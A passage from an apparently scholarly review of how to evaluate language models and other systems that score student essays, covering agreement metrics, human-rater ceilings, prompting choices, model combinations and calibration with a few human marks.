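| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Mean squared error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standardized mean difference | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark. **Mean squared error (MSE)** averages the squares of these distances, so a few large errors raise it a lot. Neither shows the direction of the errors. The severe and jumbled models have the same MAE and MSE, although adding one mark to every essay would make the severe model perfect and leave the jumbled model's ordering unchanged. Both measures also depend on the scale. An MAE of 1 is large on a scale of 0–3 but small on a scale of 0–60.

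**Pearson and Spearman correlation.** Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks of the essays, so it measures only how well the order matches. Neither measures how severe the marking is. In *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) point out that a correlation can be high even if every mark is too high by the same number of points. They also note that a single outlier can distort Pearson correlation, and that rank correlations become less reliable with many ties, which are unavoidable if hundreds of essays share six possible marks.

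*Comparing English Essay Scoring* reports a correlation of 0.58 between ChatGPT-4o's marks and human marks on 1,244 essays by learners of English. A Bland–Altman analysis, which plots the difference between two marks against their average, also showed systematic discrepancies at the extremes of the scale, which the correlation alone would not have located.

**Exact and adjacent agreement.** Exact agreement is the share of essays to which the model and the human rater give the same mark. Adjacent agreement also accepts a difference of one point. Both are easy to explain to a teacher, but neither corrects for chance. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) notes that giving every essay the most frequent mark can produce an accuracy of 60% or more, while kappa is 0. Adjacent agreement is even less informative on a short scale. If marks run from 0 to 3, a model that gives every essay a 2 is within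 one point of the rater on all essays except those the rater marked 0.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) used adjacent agreement alongside QWK because the human and model scores both clustered around their averages, which can make QWK misleading.

The **standardized mean difference (SMD)** is the model's mean mark minus the human raters' mean mark, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks (some researchers divide by a pooled standard deviation). It measures the model's severity relative to the human raters on a common scale. Opposite errors cancel, so the squeezed model has an SMD of 0 even though it marks the weakest essay too high and the strongest too low.

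The squeezed model makes the smallest errors in the table but has a lower QWK than the severe one. The severe model is ideal for ranking applicants, but the squeezed one does less harm when students are told their marks. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports per-prompt QWK, a correlation and the SMD. A full table of human marks against model marks is better still.

### The spread of marks and the number of score points

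QWK depends on the essays as well as on the scorer. Suppose a model's squared errors average 0.5 per essay and its mean score matches the human mean. If the human marks and the model's marks both have a variance of 1.25, the chance disagreement is 2.5 per essay and QWK is 0.80. If the essays are more alike and both variances are 0.5, the chance disagreement is 1 and the same average error gives a QWK of 0.50.

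*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, shows that quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can change even when the share of exact matches stays the same. On ASAP's question about why an author ends a story as she does, their scorer matched the official mark on 66% of essays and had a QWK of 0.765. They then altered the table of results by hand, keeping the 66% but moving more of the matches to a single mark near the middle of the scale, and QWK fell to 0.599. When they moved those matches to the end of the scale, QWK rose to 0.855.

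They also constructed an extreme case, with 1,000 essays that nearly all get a 9. Two raters disagree on only four of them, yet QWK is about 0.49. The low figure is partly justified, because almost none of the essays test whether the raters can tell good writing from bad, and on the few that do, the raters mostly disagree.

The number of possible marks also affects measured agreement. When Yannakoudakis and Cummins merged marks on a 40-point scale into fewer and fewer bands, down to three, all the agreement measures they tested changed, and QWK was the most sensitive. Doewes and colleagues found that whether a scorer passes a threshold can depend on how researchers combine the two raters' marks. On ASAP's question about the cyclist, one scorer had a QWK of 0.675 against the average of the two marks and 0.702 against their sum.

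Doewes and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger scale. But doubling every mark leaves QWK unchanged, since the observed and chance disagreements both quadruple, so the difference probably comes from rounding. Marks of 2 and 3 average 2.5, which must be rounded to 2 or 3 on the original scale, while their sum, 5, needs no rounding.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC2, which assumes less chance agreement than kappa does when marks bunch together. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also favor variants of AC2, after finding that QWK could be unstable or misleading depending on dataset size, the balance of marks and the score range.

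AC2 also has a serious weakness, which is that it can be high even when a model does not distinguish between any two essays. If human raters pass 80 of 100 essays and a model passes all 100, kappa is 0 but the AC coefficient is 0.76. Yannakoudakis and Cummins use a similar case as one of their examples against kappa. Their model agrees with the raters on 65% of essays but has a kappa of 0, which they consider a paradox. However, it passes 75% of the essays the raters passed and 75% of those they failed, so its marks are unrelated to theirs and a kappa of 0 seems right.

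AC2 can usefully supplement QWK when marks bunch heavily, but should not replace it. It is safest to compare models on the same essays and never to compare QWKs across corpora.

### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

A QWK of 0.70 may be poor on essays where trained raters reach 0.85 with each other, but very good where they reach 0.50. Before using the human figure as a benchmark, a researcher should find out how the testing program paired its raters and settled their disagreements.

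In most large programs the two raters come from a pool, and different pairs mark different essays. ELLIPSE, for example, assigned its pairs at random. The "rater 1" and "rater 2" columns therefore each mix scores from many people, and differences in how severely those people grade add noise. Many public corpora leave out the raters' identities, so researchers cannot separate this noise from other disagreement.

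Human–human agreement should be calculated from the two raters' original, independent marks, because marks agree more closely after the raters have discussed an essay or a third rater has replaced an outlying mark. The rule for combining marks also affects the comparison. Perelman noted that the official mark in half of the ASAP sets is the higher of the two, so on those sets a model that marks exactly like one of the raters will appear to mark too harshly.

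Most studies then compare the model's agreement with the average of two raters to the raters' agreement with each other. An average is less noisy than a single mark, so the model has an easier target than the raters do. Uto calculated how much easier using classical test theory, which treats each mark as a true score plus random error.

Suppose the true scores of a set of essays have a variance of 3 and each rater's error has a variance of 1. Three-quarters of the variance in a single mark then comes from the true scores, so two raters' marks correlate at 0.75. Averaging the two marks halves the error variance to 0.5, and the reliability of the average is 3 / 3.5, or 0.857. Two ceilings follow:

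- A perfect model, which always gives the true score, has a correlation with the average of √0.857, or 0.93. It can't reach 1, because the average itself contains errors.
- A model exactly as accurate as one human rater has a correlation with the average of √(0.75 × 0.857), or 0.80.

A model no better than either of two raters can agree with their average at 0.80 while the raters agree with each other at only 0.75, so a paper could report that the model beat human agreement. Adding raters raises the highest agreement a model can reach. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* uses 961 French exam essays, each scored by at least nine raters. With nine raters, a perfect model would reach 0.98 under the same assumptions.

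Uto estimated these figures for two real corpora. The table also gives results for two fine-tuned scorers, BERT and a stronger one (NPCR on ASAP, MTAA on ELLIPSE).

| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE traits |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Ceiling for a model as accurate as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Ceiling for a perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
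| Stronger fine-tuned scorer | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ASAP, BERT looks as good as a human rater against a benchmark of 0.754, but it falls short of the fair benchmark of 0.805. The stronger scorers exceed that benchmark on both corpora, although their results come from slightly different set-ups. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. BERT scored 0.803 on the letter about computers, where the human-like ceiling was 0.777, but only 0.698 on the library censorship essay, where the ceiling was 0.855.

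The ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters share a habit, such as overrating long essays, averaging their scores does not remove it. Uto notes that an ideal model's real ceiling would then be lower. A scorer that had learned the same habit could also exceed the human-like ceiling without judging the writing any better.

A researcher can avoid most of this by computing the model's QWK with each rater separately and comparing both figures with the QWK between the two raters.

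### The Estonian school-leaving essays

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied Estonia's upper secondary exam. Two raters mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and the student gets the average. If the marks differ by more than 30%, a third rater reads the essay. This happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Students appealed 96 results in 2024, and 60% of the appeals raised the mark.

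The essays came from a spring 2024 trial of the digital exam, 781 by grade 9 students and 764 by grade 12 students. Two raters had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine aspects, for a maximum total of 27. Karjus and colleagues had several OpenAI and Google models score the essays zero-shot, with a separate request for each aspect. They used the average of the two raters' scores as the reference. The human totals averaged 16.08 in grade 9 and 13.92 in grade 12.

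| Grade and model | Average difference from human total | MAE | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12, GPT-4.1, stricter instructions | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

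GPT-4.1's grade 12 scores were off by 4.97 points on average, almost entirely because it was too lenient. It was much less lenient in grade 9, so a correction based on one exam would have been wrong for the other. Telling it to be stricter hardly helped. The o4-mini model had no average bias but was still off by an average of 2.68 points per essay. Its errors went in both directions, so shifting the scale would not remove them.

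Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models performed comparably to human raters, "always staying within the human score range". But in their table, between 32% and 64% of the totals fell outside that range. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower human mark on each aspect and its upper end is the sum of the higher. If one rater gives 3 and 1 on two aspects and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. Their text also gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's bias as −0.36, but the table's −3.66 must be right, because they call this bias the largest in grade 9 and GPT-4.1's was +1.71.

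Another of their comparisons is too hard on the models. For each aspect, they compare a model's MAE with the two raters' average distance from the mean of their marks. Each rater's mark is part of that mean and pulls it closer. If errors are independent and equally large, a third human rater as good as the first two would be about 1.7 times as far from the mean as they are. A model could therefore have a much higher MAE than the raters and still be as accurate as a person.

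The study reports neither QWK nor a correlation, so it does not show how well each model ranked the essays. For GPT-4.1 in grade 12, ranking is the main question, because lenient scores would be fairly easy to correct if the model ranked the essays well.

### Acceptance thresholds

Testing programs need a rule for when a scorer is good enough. The usual source is Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, an ETS study, set out its thresholds:

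- QWK or the correlation between the model's marks and the human marks should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between model and human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The SMD should be less than 0.15 in either direction.

The threshold is 0.70 because 0.70 squared is 0.49, meaning the model accounts for about half of the variance in the human marks. That reasoning suits a correlation better than QWK, which also falls if the model's marks are too high or too low overall. Williamson and colleagues intended the rules for automated scoring used alongside human raters, and they wanted testing programs to check the quality of the human marks first and then the effect on students' final results. Later studies often keep only the 0.70 threshold. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still describes values above 0.70 as generally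 acceptable and above 0.80 as strong. Other researchers use a verbal scale, and on the one in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) a QWK of 0.65 already counts as "substantial" agreement.

The fixed threshold of 0.70 doesn't account for how reliable the human marks are. On ELLIPSE, the stronger scorer falls short of it at 0.685, although the human raters agreed with each other at only 0.501.

The 0.10 rule solves that problem but is too lenient when a model's agreement is measured against the average of the raters' marks. On ASAP's story-ending question, the raters agreed with each other at 0.851 and BERT agreed with their average at 0.764, so BERT passes with a gap of 0.087. The fair comparison is with Uto's human-like ceiling of 0.885, which makes the gap 0.121, so BERT fails.

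The SMD rule is the hardest one for language models to meet when they work from instructions alone. In the Estonian grade 12 exam, GPT-4.1 gave essays an average of 4.68 points more than human raters did. This would break the rule however the marks were spread, because an SMD of 0.15 would require a standard deviation of at least 31, which is impossible for marks between 0 and 27.

Casabianca and colleagues examined an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It measures how much better the model predicts the true scores than someone who gives every essay the average mark:

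PRMSE = 1 − MSE(model, true score) / variance of the true scores

Nobody can observe the true scores, but essays with two human marks make it possible to estimate the raters' error variance. Subtracting that variance from the model's mean squared error (MSE) against a single rater gives the numerator of the fraction in proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). A perfect model has a PRMSE of 1 even if the raters are unreliable, so PRMSE avoids the main fault of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It needs a sample of double-marked essays, and in 2023 it had no accepted threshold.

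Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question where the scorer had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. This conflict is a good reason to be careful with all three figures. If the QWK and PRMSE came from the same essays and the raters' errors were random, a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least about 0.4, so part of the gap is probably estimation error.

### Testing whether two models differ

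Suppose one model has a QWK of 0.76 and another 0.74 on the same essays. The difference may come from the particular essays in the test set. The paired bootstrap is a simple way to find out:

1. Draw essays at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original set. For per-prompt QWK, do this within each essay prompt.
2. For every essay drawn, keep the human mark and both models' marks together.
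3. Compute QWK for each model on this sample and record the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval, and if it excludes 0, the gap is unlikely to be an accident of which essays were in the set.

Keeping each essay's marks together matters because some essays are hard for every model. A sample with many hard essays lowers both models' agreement figures but leaves the difference between them fairly steady.

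The size of the test set limits how small a difference between models can be detected. For a correlation of about 0.75, the standard error is roughly 0.04 with 97 scripts, the size of CLC-FCE's double-marked test set, and 0.01 with 1,800 essays. The interval for the difference between two models is usually narrower than these figures suggest, but a gap of 0.02 on 97 scripts is very weak evidence that one model is better. Comparing many models also increases the chance of a false positive. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

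A bootstrap over essays also doesn't measure how much results would vary on new essay prompts. Counting how many of ASAP's eight prompts each model wins is a useful check. If two models are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all eight is 1 in 128.

A language model can also give the same essay different marks on different runs. The simplest check is to run each model several times, compute QWK for each run, and see whether the gap between models is larger than the spread between runs. Averaging each essay's marks across runs usually improves them, but the resulting QWK then applies to a scorer that costs several times as much to use.

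*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which uses "prompts" to mean scoring instructions, warns against relying only on consistency between runs. A model may be very consistent because it makes the same mistake each time. The result also applies only to that model with those instructions, and a small change in their wording might change the marks more than ten repeated runs would.

Generalizability theory handles these sources of variation together. Several models mark every essay with several versions of the instructions, and analysis of variance splits the variation in the marks into parts. One part is real differences between essays, which is the signal. Another is severity, where a model or a set of instructions shifts all marks up or down. The rest comes from interactions, where changing the model or the instructions reorders the essays.

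The generalizability coefficient counts only differences in how the models rank the essays as error, while the dependability coefficient also counts differences in severity. Comparing the two separates order from level, as comparing correlation with QWK does. If the variance is 1.0 between essays, 0.2 from severity and 0.3 from ranking differences, one model has a generalizability of 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 and a dependability of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Averaging the marks of three models divides both error terms by three, which raises the coefficients to 0.91 and 0.86.

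*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applied the method to essay scorers built from six neural networks that turn text into numbers and four components that turn those numbers into marks. Across two writing tasks, the choice of network and component barely changed the general level of the marks, accounting for less than 0.5% of the variance. Most of the error came from interactions with individual writers. Generalizability was 0.773 and dependability 0.763, so almost all of the unreliability was in how the writers were ranked.

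Scoring reliability can also differ between groups of writers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) cites research on elementary school writing scored by PEG, the program Page began in the 1960s. PEG was about as reliable as human raters for most children, but struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings before their scores were acceptably reliable.

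Neither coefficient involves the human marks unless the researcher includes people among the raters. If all the models overrate long essays in the same way, they will agree with one another, and both coefficients will be high.

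## Setting a language model to score essays

Researchers who use a language model to score essays make many small choices about the rubric, examples, output format and so on, and these choices rarely match. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (November 2026) has one of the simplest set-ups. Its scoring instructions tell the model that it is an expert essay rater who must use only the rubric provided. The official six-level rubric comes next, then the student's essay, then a request for a whole number from 1 to 6. The model returns the number and a one-sentence rationale.

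Eighteen open-weight models marked 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays this way. Their QWK with the human marks ranged from 0.268 for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to 0.604 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, with a median of 0.481. The QWK between human raters on this corpus is 0.745. Researchers have tried to close that gap by changing almost every step of the procedure.

### The scoring instructions

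*Close in Order* left the essay prompt and the source texts out of its instructions, although every ASAP 2.0 essay argues from a text. A model scoring an essay about exploring Venus therefore could not check whether the student had reported the article correctly. The study did not test how much the omission affected the scores. Including both is safer, and a page or two of extra text adds well under a cent per essay.

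In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) measured how much fuller instructions improve scoring. They used 541 essays that American third and fourth graders wrote in 2018 about national parks and crabs. Trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, for a total between 6 and 30. The simplest instructions contained the task, the rubric and a request to reason step by step. A fuller version also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knows how children of that age write, and the fullest added five scored essays. From the simplest to the fullest version, QWK on the total score rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for GPT-4o, from 0.43 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.30 to 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.

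Such gains are not guaranteed. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models, the newest of them GPT-5 mini, on two ASAP prompts and on DREsS. Stating the student's grade level or adding two marked essays brought modest improvements in some cases and none in others. Each model's marks also stayed highly correlated across different instructions, so changing the instructions seems to have raised or lowered the marks more than it reordered the essays. If the same is true of Huang and Wilson's models, the five examples mainly showed them how raters of young children's essays use the scale.

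There is little evidence on whether to include the full rubric or a shortened one. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lui Yoshida tried three rubrics on TOEFL11 with four small models of the time. Three of the models agreed slightly better with the raters when the rubric was more detailed, but the differences were not significant, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse. Agreement reached only about 0.6. The full official text is still the better default because the human raters worked from it, and their disagreements with a model that has seen only part of it are harder to interpret.

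A model can give one holistic mark, or mark each trait and combine the results. *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both approaches with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. When asked to reason and then give one overall mark, the model had an average QWK of 0.19 on ASAP and 0.02 on TOEFL11. Multi-Trait Specification, a method from 2024, creates a rubric for each trait, marks the traits separately and rescales the combined result. It reached 0.39 on ASAP and 0.36 on TOEFL11. Some of that gain may come from the rescaling rather than from marking traits separately.

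Errors in trait marks carry over into the total. *Close in Order* reports that *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found models consistently too severe on lower-order traits, presumably those such as grammar and spelling.

Marked examples can change the results more than anything else in the instructions, but they don't always improve them. Choi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B mark three corpora with zero, five and twenty examples. The table gives the average QWK over all the marks that each corpus provides.

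| Marked examples | ASAP++ | TOEFL11 | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.259 | 0.395 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.432 |
| 20 | 0.603 | 0.499 | 0.368 |

Twenty examples led to better scoring than five only on ASAP++, and to worse scoring on the two corpora of essays by learners of English. Choi and colleagues suspect that too many examples can make a model's scoring worse, though this may be less of a problem for larger and newer models.

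An early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored essays less accurately when it was given marked examples. In *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning*, Kim, Mozer and colleagues (2025) had it score 2,687 essays by fourth to seventh graders about iPads in school, on a scale of 1 to 7. Its root mean squared error was 1.12 points with the rubric alone and 1.66 points with seven marked essays added.

Kim and colleagues chose one example for each score level, which seems wise because it shows the model both ends of the scale. The examples should also come from the same essay prompt, have scores that two raters agreed on, and be kept out of the test set. Trying several sets and reporting how much the results vary guards against mistaking a lucky choice of examples for a typical result.

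### Reasoning, output format and repeated runs

Asking a model to reason before it marks is often recommended, but the evidence is mixed. When Kim and colleagues added a reminder to consider each criterion in the rubric, GPT-3.5's error with examples in the prompt fell from 1.66 to 1.45, which was still higher than with the rubric alone. Many newer models reason at length without being asked. In *Close in Order*, Kimi-K2.6 generated 1,862 tokens (pieces of words) per essay and reached a QWK of 0.493, while Gemma-4-31B generated 62 and reached 0.578. At list prices, marking 1,000 essays cost $7.20 with Kimi and $0.29 with Gemma.

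*Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific kind of reasoning on two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. The model chooses a provisional score, explains why the essay should not get the next score down or the next score up, and then gives its final score. Average QWK over the eight ASAP prompts rose from 0.430 to 0.462 for DeepSeek and from 0.446 to 0.473 for Qwen.

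Asking only why the essay should not get the lower mark worked better still, with 0.471 and 0.506. Both models had been marking too low on ASAP, and this question directs them to the essay's strengths. With a lenient model, it would probably make the marks less accurate.

The order of the mark and the rationale also matters. The format in *Close in Order* puts the mark first, so unless the model reasons beforehand, the rationale cannot affect the mark. Jin and colleagues had their model write feedback before the mark. But when they trained it with rewards for accurate marks alone, QWK on the letters about computers rose from 0.05 to above 0.83, while an automated rating of the feedback fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Readers may therefore learn little from the text before a mark about how the model arrived at it.

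Some answers are unusable because a program can't find the mark in them. *Close in Order* used constrained decoding, which blocks any output that doesn't fit the required format, on services that supported it. A fallback program searched the other answers for anything that looked like a mark. This worked for nearly every model, but Qwen3.5-397B produced a usable mark for only 22% of the essays. Its QWK of 0.427 covers only those essays, which may be easier to mark than the rest. Strict formats can also make a model's reasoning worse, according to a 2024 study that *Close in Order* cites.

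A mark can also be missing because the model refuses to mark the essay, perhaps because the student describes violence. In a fair comparison, researchers retry the request, report each model's share of missing marks, and compute agreement only on essays that all the models marked. A model with as many missing marks as Qwen3.5-397B is better left out, since including it would leave fewer essays on which to compare the others. In a school, a person has to mark any essay the model did not.

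Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Kim and colleagues set it to 0, and so did *Close in Order* for its open-weight models. Baumartz and colleagues used 0.8, and Mathew and colleagues kept each model's default.

A temperature of 0 makes results easier to repeat but hides the model's uncertainty. If a model gives 3 a probability of 51% and 4 a probability of 49%, it will return 3 nearly every time, whereas averaging many runs at a higher temperature would give about 3.5. Choi and colleagues got the same information from a single run by averaging the two most probable marks, weighted by their probabilities. This is always possible with open-weight models, but closed services may not provide the probabilities.

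In a 2024 study that Kim and colleagues cite, ChatGPT was more consistent than human raters, but largely because it gave so many marks in the middle of the scale.

### Combining models

In *Close in Order*, taking the median of several models' marks didn't help, though it should cancel some of their individual errors. The median mark had a QWK of 0.594 for the three best models, 0.584 for the five best, and 0.535 for all 17 models with nearly complete marks, while GLM-5.2 alone reached 0.604.

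The models tended to make the same errors. The median QWK was 0.529 between two models, slightly higher than the 0.481 between a model and the raters, and 0.630 between two models from the same family. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study in which combining two models with opposite biases did improve scoring.

In *Close in Order*, the more closely a model agreed with the other models, the more closely it agreed with the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A researcher with no human marks could therefore use agreement between models to discard the weakest ones. Using it to choose among the best models is less safe, because they may share a mistake.

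Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. For 91 of 103 criteria, the best combination of model and instructions could replace one of the human raters without lowering the group's agreement. Most of these criteria are yes/no questions, such as whether the student named the most likely diagnosis, and are probably easier to mark than a whole essay. The researchers also tried about fifty combinations, and the best one will look better than it is unless they choose it on separate answers.

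### Comparing essays in pairs

A model can also read two essays and pick the better one, which may be easier than placing a single essay on a scale. Shibata and Miyamura published a method of this kind in 2025 called LCES (LLM-based Comparative Essay Scoring). It has three steps:

1. The model reads many pairs of essays along with the full rubric, reasons about each pair and picks the better essay.
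2. RankNet, a small neural network, learns from these choices to give each essay a number, so that the winner of a pair tends to get the higher one.
3. A linear formula stretches the numbers over the range of the rubric.

LCES needs no human marks. Choi and colleagues report that with Llama 3.1 8B it reached an average QWK of 0.67 on ASAP and 0.63 on TOEFL11, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 for Multi-Trait Specification with the same model.

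Choi and colleagues' own method compares each essay with 16 others, in both orders because models tend to favor an essay for its position. The share of comparisons an essay wins becomes its provisional mark. A smaller model then trains on the least uncertain tenth of these marks, so it can mark new essays one at a time. This method reached 0.58 on ASAP and 0.68 on TOEFL11. Choi and colleagues also rebuilt LCES, whose code is not public, and got 0.65 on ASAP. When they gave the rebuilt version the comparisons from their own method, which uses a much shorter rubric and no reasoning, it reached only 0.57.

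Comparisons show only which essays are better than others, not how good any of them is. If thirty essays all deserve a 5 or a 6, the comparisons will still place some below others, and stretching the results over a scale from 1 to 6 will give some good essays a 1. The method of Choi and colleagues has a version of this problem. It spreads essays fairly evenly over the scale, which suits TOEFL11's three levels. The stories about laughter in ASAP have 61 possible marks, and most of the human marks are near the middle. On those stories, the method scored 0.42, while LCES scored 0.64.

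The procedure is also expensive, with up to 32 requests per essay instead of one.

### Too harsh or too lenient

Studies disagree about whether language models mark too harshly or too leniently. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama gave lower marks than the human raters on ASAP, with ChatGPT the harsher of the two. In the Estonian exam, GPT-4.1 was far too lenient with grade 12. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) also reports research that found AI tools lenient on average.

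The same model can score too harshly in one test and too generously in another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored ASAP essays too low in the tests by Jin and colleagues, but in *Close in Order* it scored ASAP 2.0 essays an average of 0.28 points higher than the raters did.

Much of the disagreement arises because models avoid both ends of the scale. In *Close in Order*, 97% of the models' marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that the raters marked 1, and 4.00 to essays that the raters marked 6. If the models' average marks rise in a straight line between those points, they match the raters' marks at about 2.8. The same model would then look lenient with a class whose essays deserve an average of 2, because it would give them about 2.5, and harsh with a class whose essays deserve an average of 4, because it would give them about 3.3.

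Even a good scorer would show some of this narrowing. Raters sometimes give a 6 to an essay that deserves a 5, so a perfect scorer's average for the essays they marked 6 would also be below 6. If two raters correlate at about 0.745, a perfect scorer's marks would have a standard deviation about 0.86 times that of one rater's marks (the square root of 0.745). The median model's ratio was 0.62, so rater error explains less than half of the narrowing. Mathew and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT and Llama models on both of their corpora.

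Models therefore look lenient on a corpus of weak essays and harsh on a corpus of strong ones. Length has a similar effect. The median model in *Close in Order* marked the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

The number of possible marks may matter too. In Jin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with plain instructions had a QWK of 0.608 on ASAP's question about why an author ends a story as she does, which has four possible marks, and 0.165 on the letters about computers, which have eleven. The tasks also differ in other ways, but a wider scale gives a model more room to score consistently too high or too low.

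Models still differ when all of this is held constant. On the same 1,000 essays, with the same rubric, average bias ranged from −0.49 points for gpt-oss-20b to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12 of the 18 models marked lower than the raters. Kimi-K2.6 had almost no bias, although, like the others, it used a narrower range of marks than the raters. A study should therefore report the average difference at each human mark as well as the overall average.

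### Calibrating the marks with a few human ones

Calibration uses a small set of human-marked essays to translate a model's marks to the raters' scale. *Close in Order* did this in several steps:

1. Draw between 25 and 400 essays with human marks, and treat the rest as new essays.
2. Average the marks of the three models that agree best with the raters on the marked essays.
3. Use least squares on the marked essays to combine this average with the logarithm of the essay's length into one continuous number.
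4. Place five cut-points that divide this number into the six marks. At first, the share of essays in each band matches the share of human marks at that level. Then move the cut-points one at a time wherever this raises QWK on the marked essays.
5. Apply the formula and the cut-points to the remaining essays.

With one set of 100 marked essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model mark) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

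and the cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. For a 610-word essay that all three models gave a 3, s is about 3.7. That is above three of the cut-points, so the essay gets a 4. The human mark was 5. An essay of 250 words with the same three model marks would have an s of about 2.5, just under the second cut-point, and would get a 2.

The table gives the average QWK on the remaining essays over 40 random draws.

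| Scorer | 25 marked essays | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, marks unchanged | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model, with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three best models, with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone, with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three best models and length, with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

(The first row changes presumably because the marked essays also determine which model counts as the best.)

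With 100 marked essays, the full method gave a 5 or a 6 to 71% of the essays that the raters had marked that high. The best model on its own did so for 9%. The share of essays scored two or more points off fell from about 7% to 3%.

*Close in Order* concludes that calibration, not model capacity, limits zero-shot scoring, but its results support a weaker conclusion. Adding cut-points to the best model lowered agreement unless 400 essays were available, because the model's whole-number marks leave few places to put them. Averaging three models gives more possible values, and with 100 marked essays this raised QWK from 0.575 to 0.621. Adding essay length raised it to 0.758. Moving cut-points can't change the order of the essays, and the models' order had only a moderate median correlation with the human marks (0.53). Most of the improvement came from the better order that essay length supplied.

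Length works so well because the raters' marks follow it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Whether marks should follow length is a question of validity. *Close in Order* advises against using length to make important decisions about students, who could write more for a better mark. Without length, the method reached 0.643 at most.

Twenty-five marked essays were enough to pass 0.70, but a set that small gives little information about the top of the scale. Only 10 of the 1,000 essays had a 6, so about four in five random sets of 25 would contain none and could not show where the boundary between 5 and 6 belongs. A teacher could also mark some of the essays that the models rated highest and lowest, as long as the calculation gives them less weight to reflect how rare they are.

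The calibration mostly carried over to new essay prompts. Fitted on six of ASAP 2.0's seven prompts and tested on the one left out, the full method averaged a QWK of 0.74 and passed 0.70 on five of the seven. One exception was the prompt about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. There, the formula learned on the other prompts lowered QWK from 0.70 to 0.63.

### Prompted, fine-tuned and feature-based scorers

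Fine-tuning can improve how a model ranks essays as well as the scale of its scores. Three of the studies compare different kinds of scorer on the same essays, and the table shows the best result for each kind.

| Study and essays | Measure | Language model, instructions only | Fine-tuned language model | Feature-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
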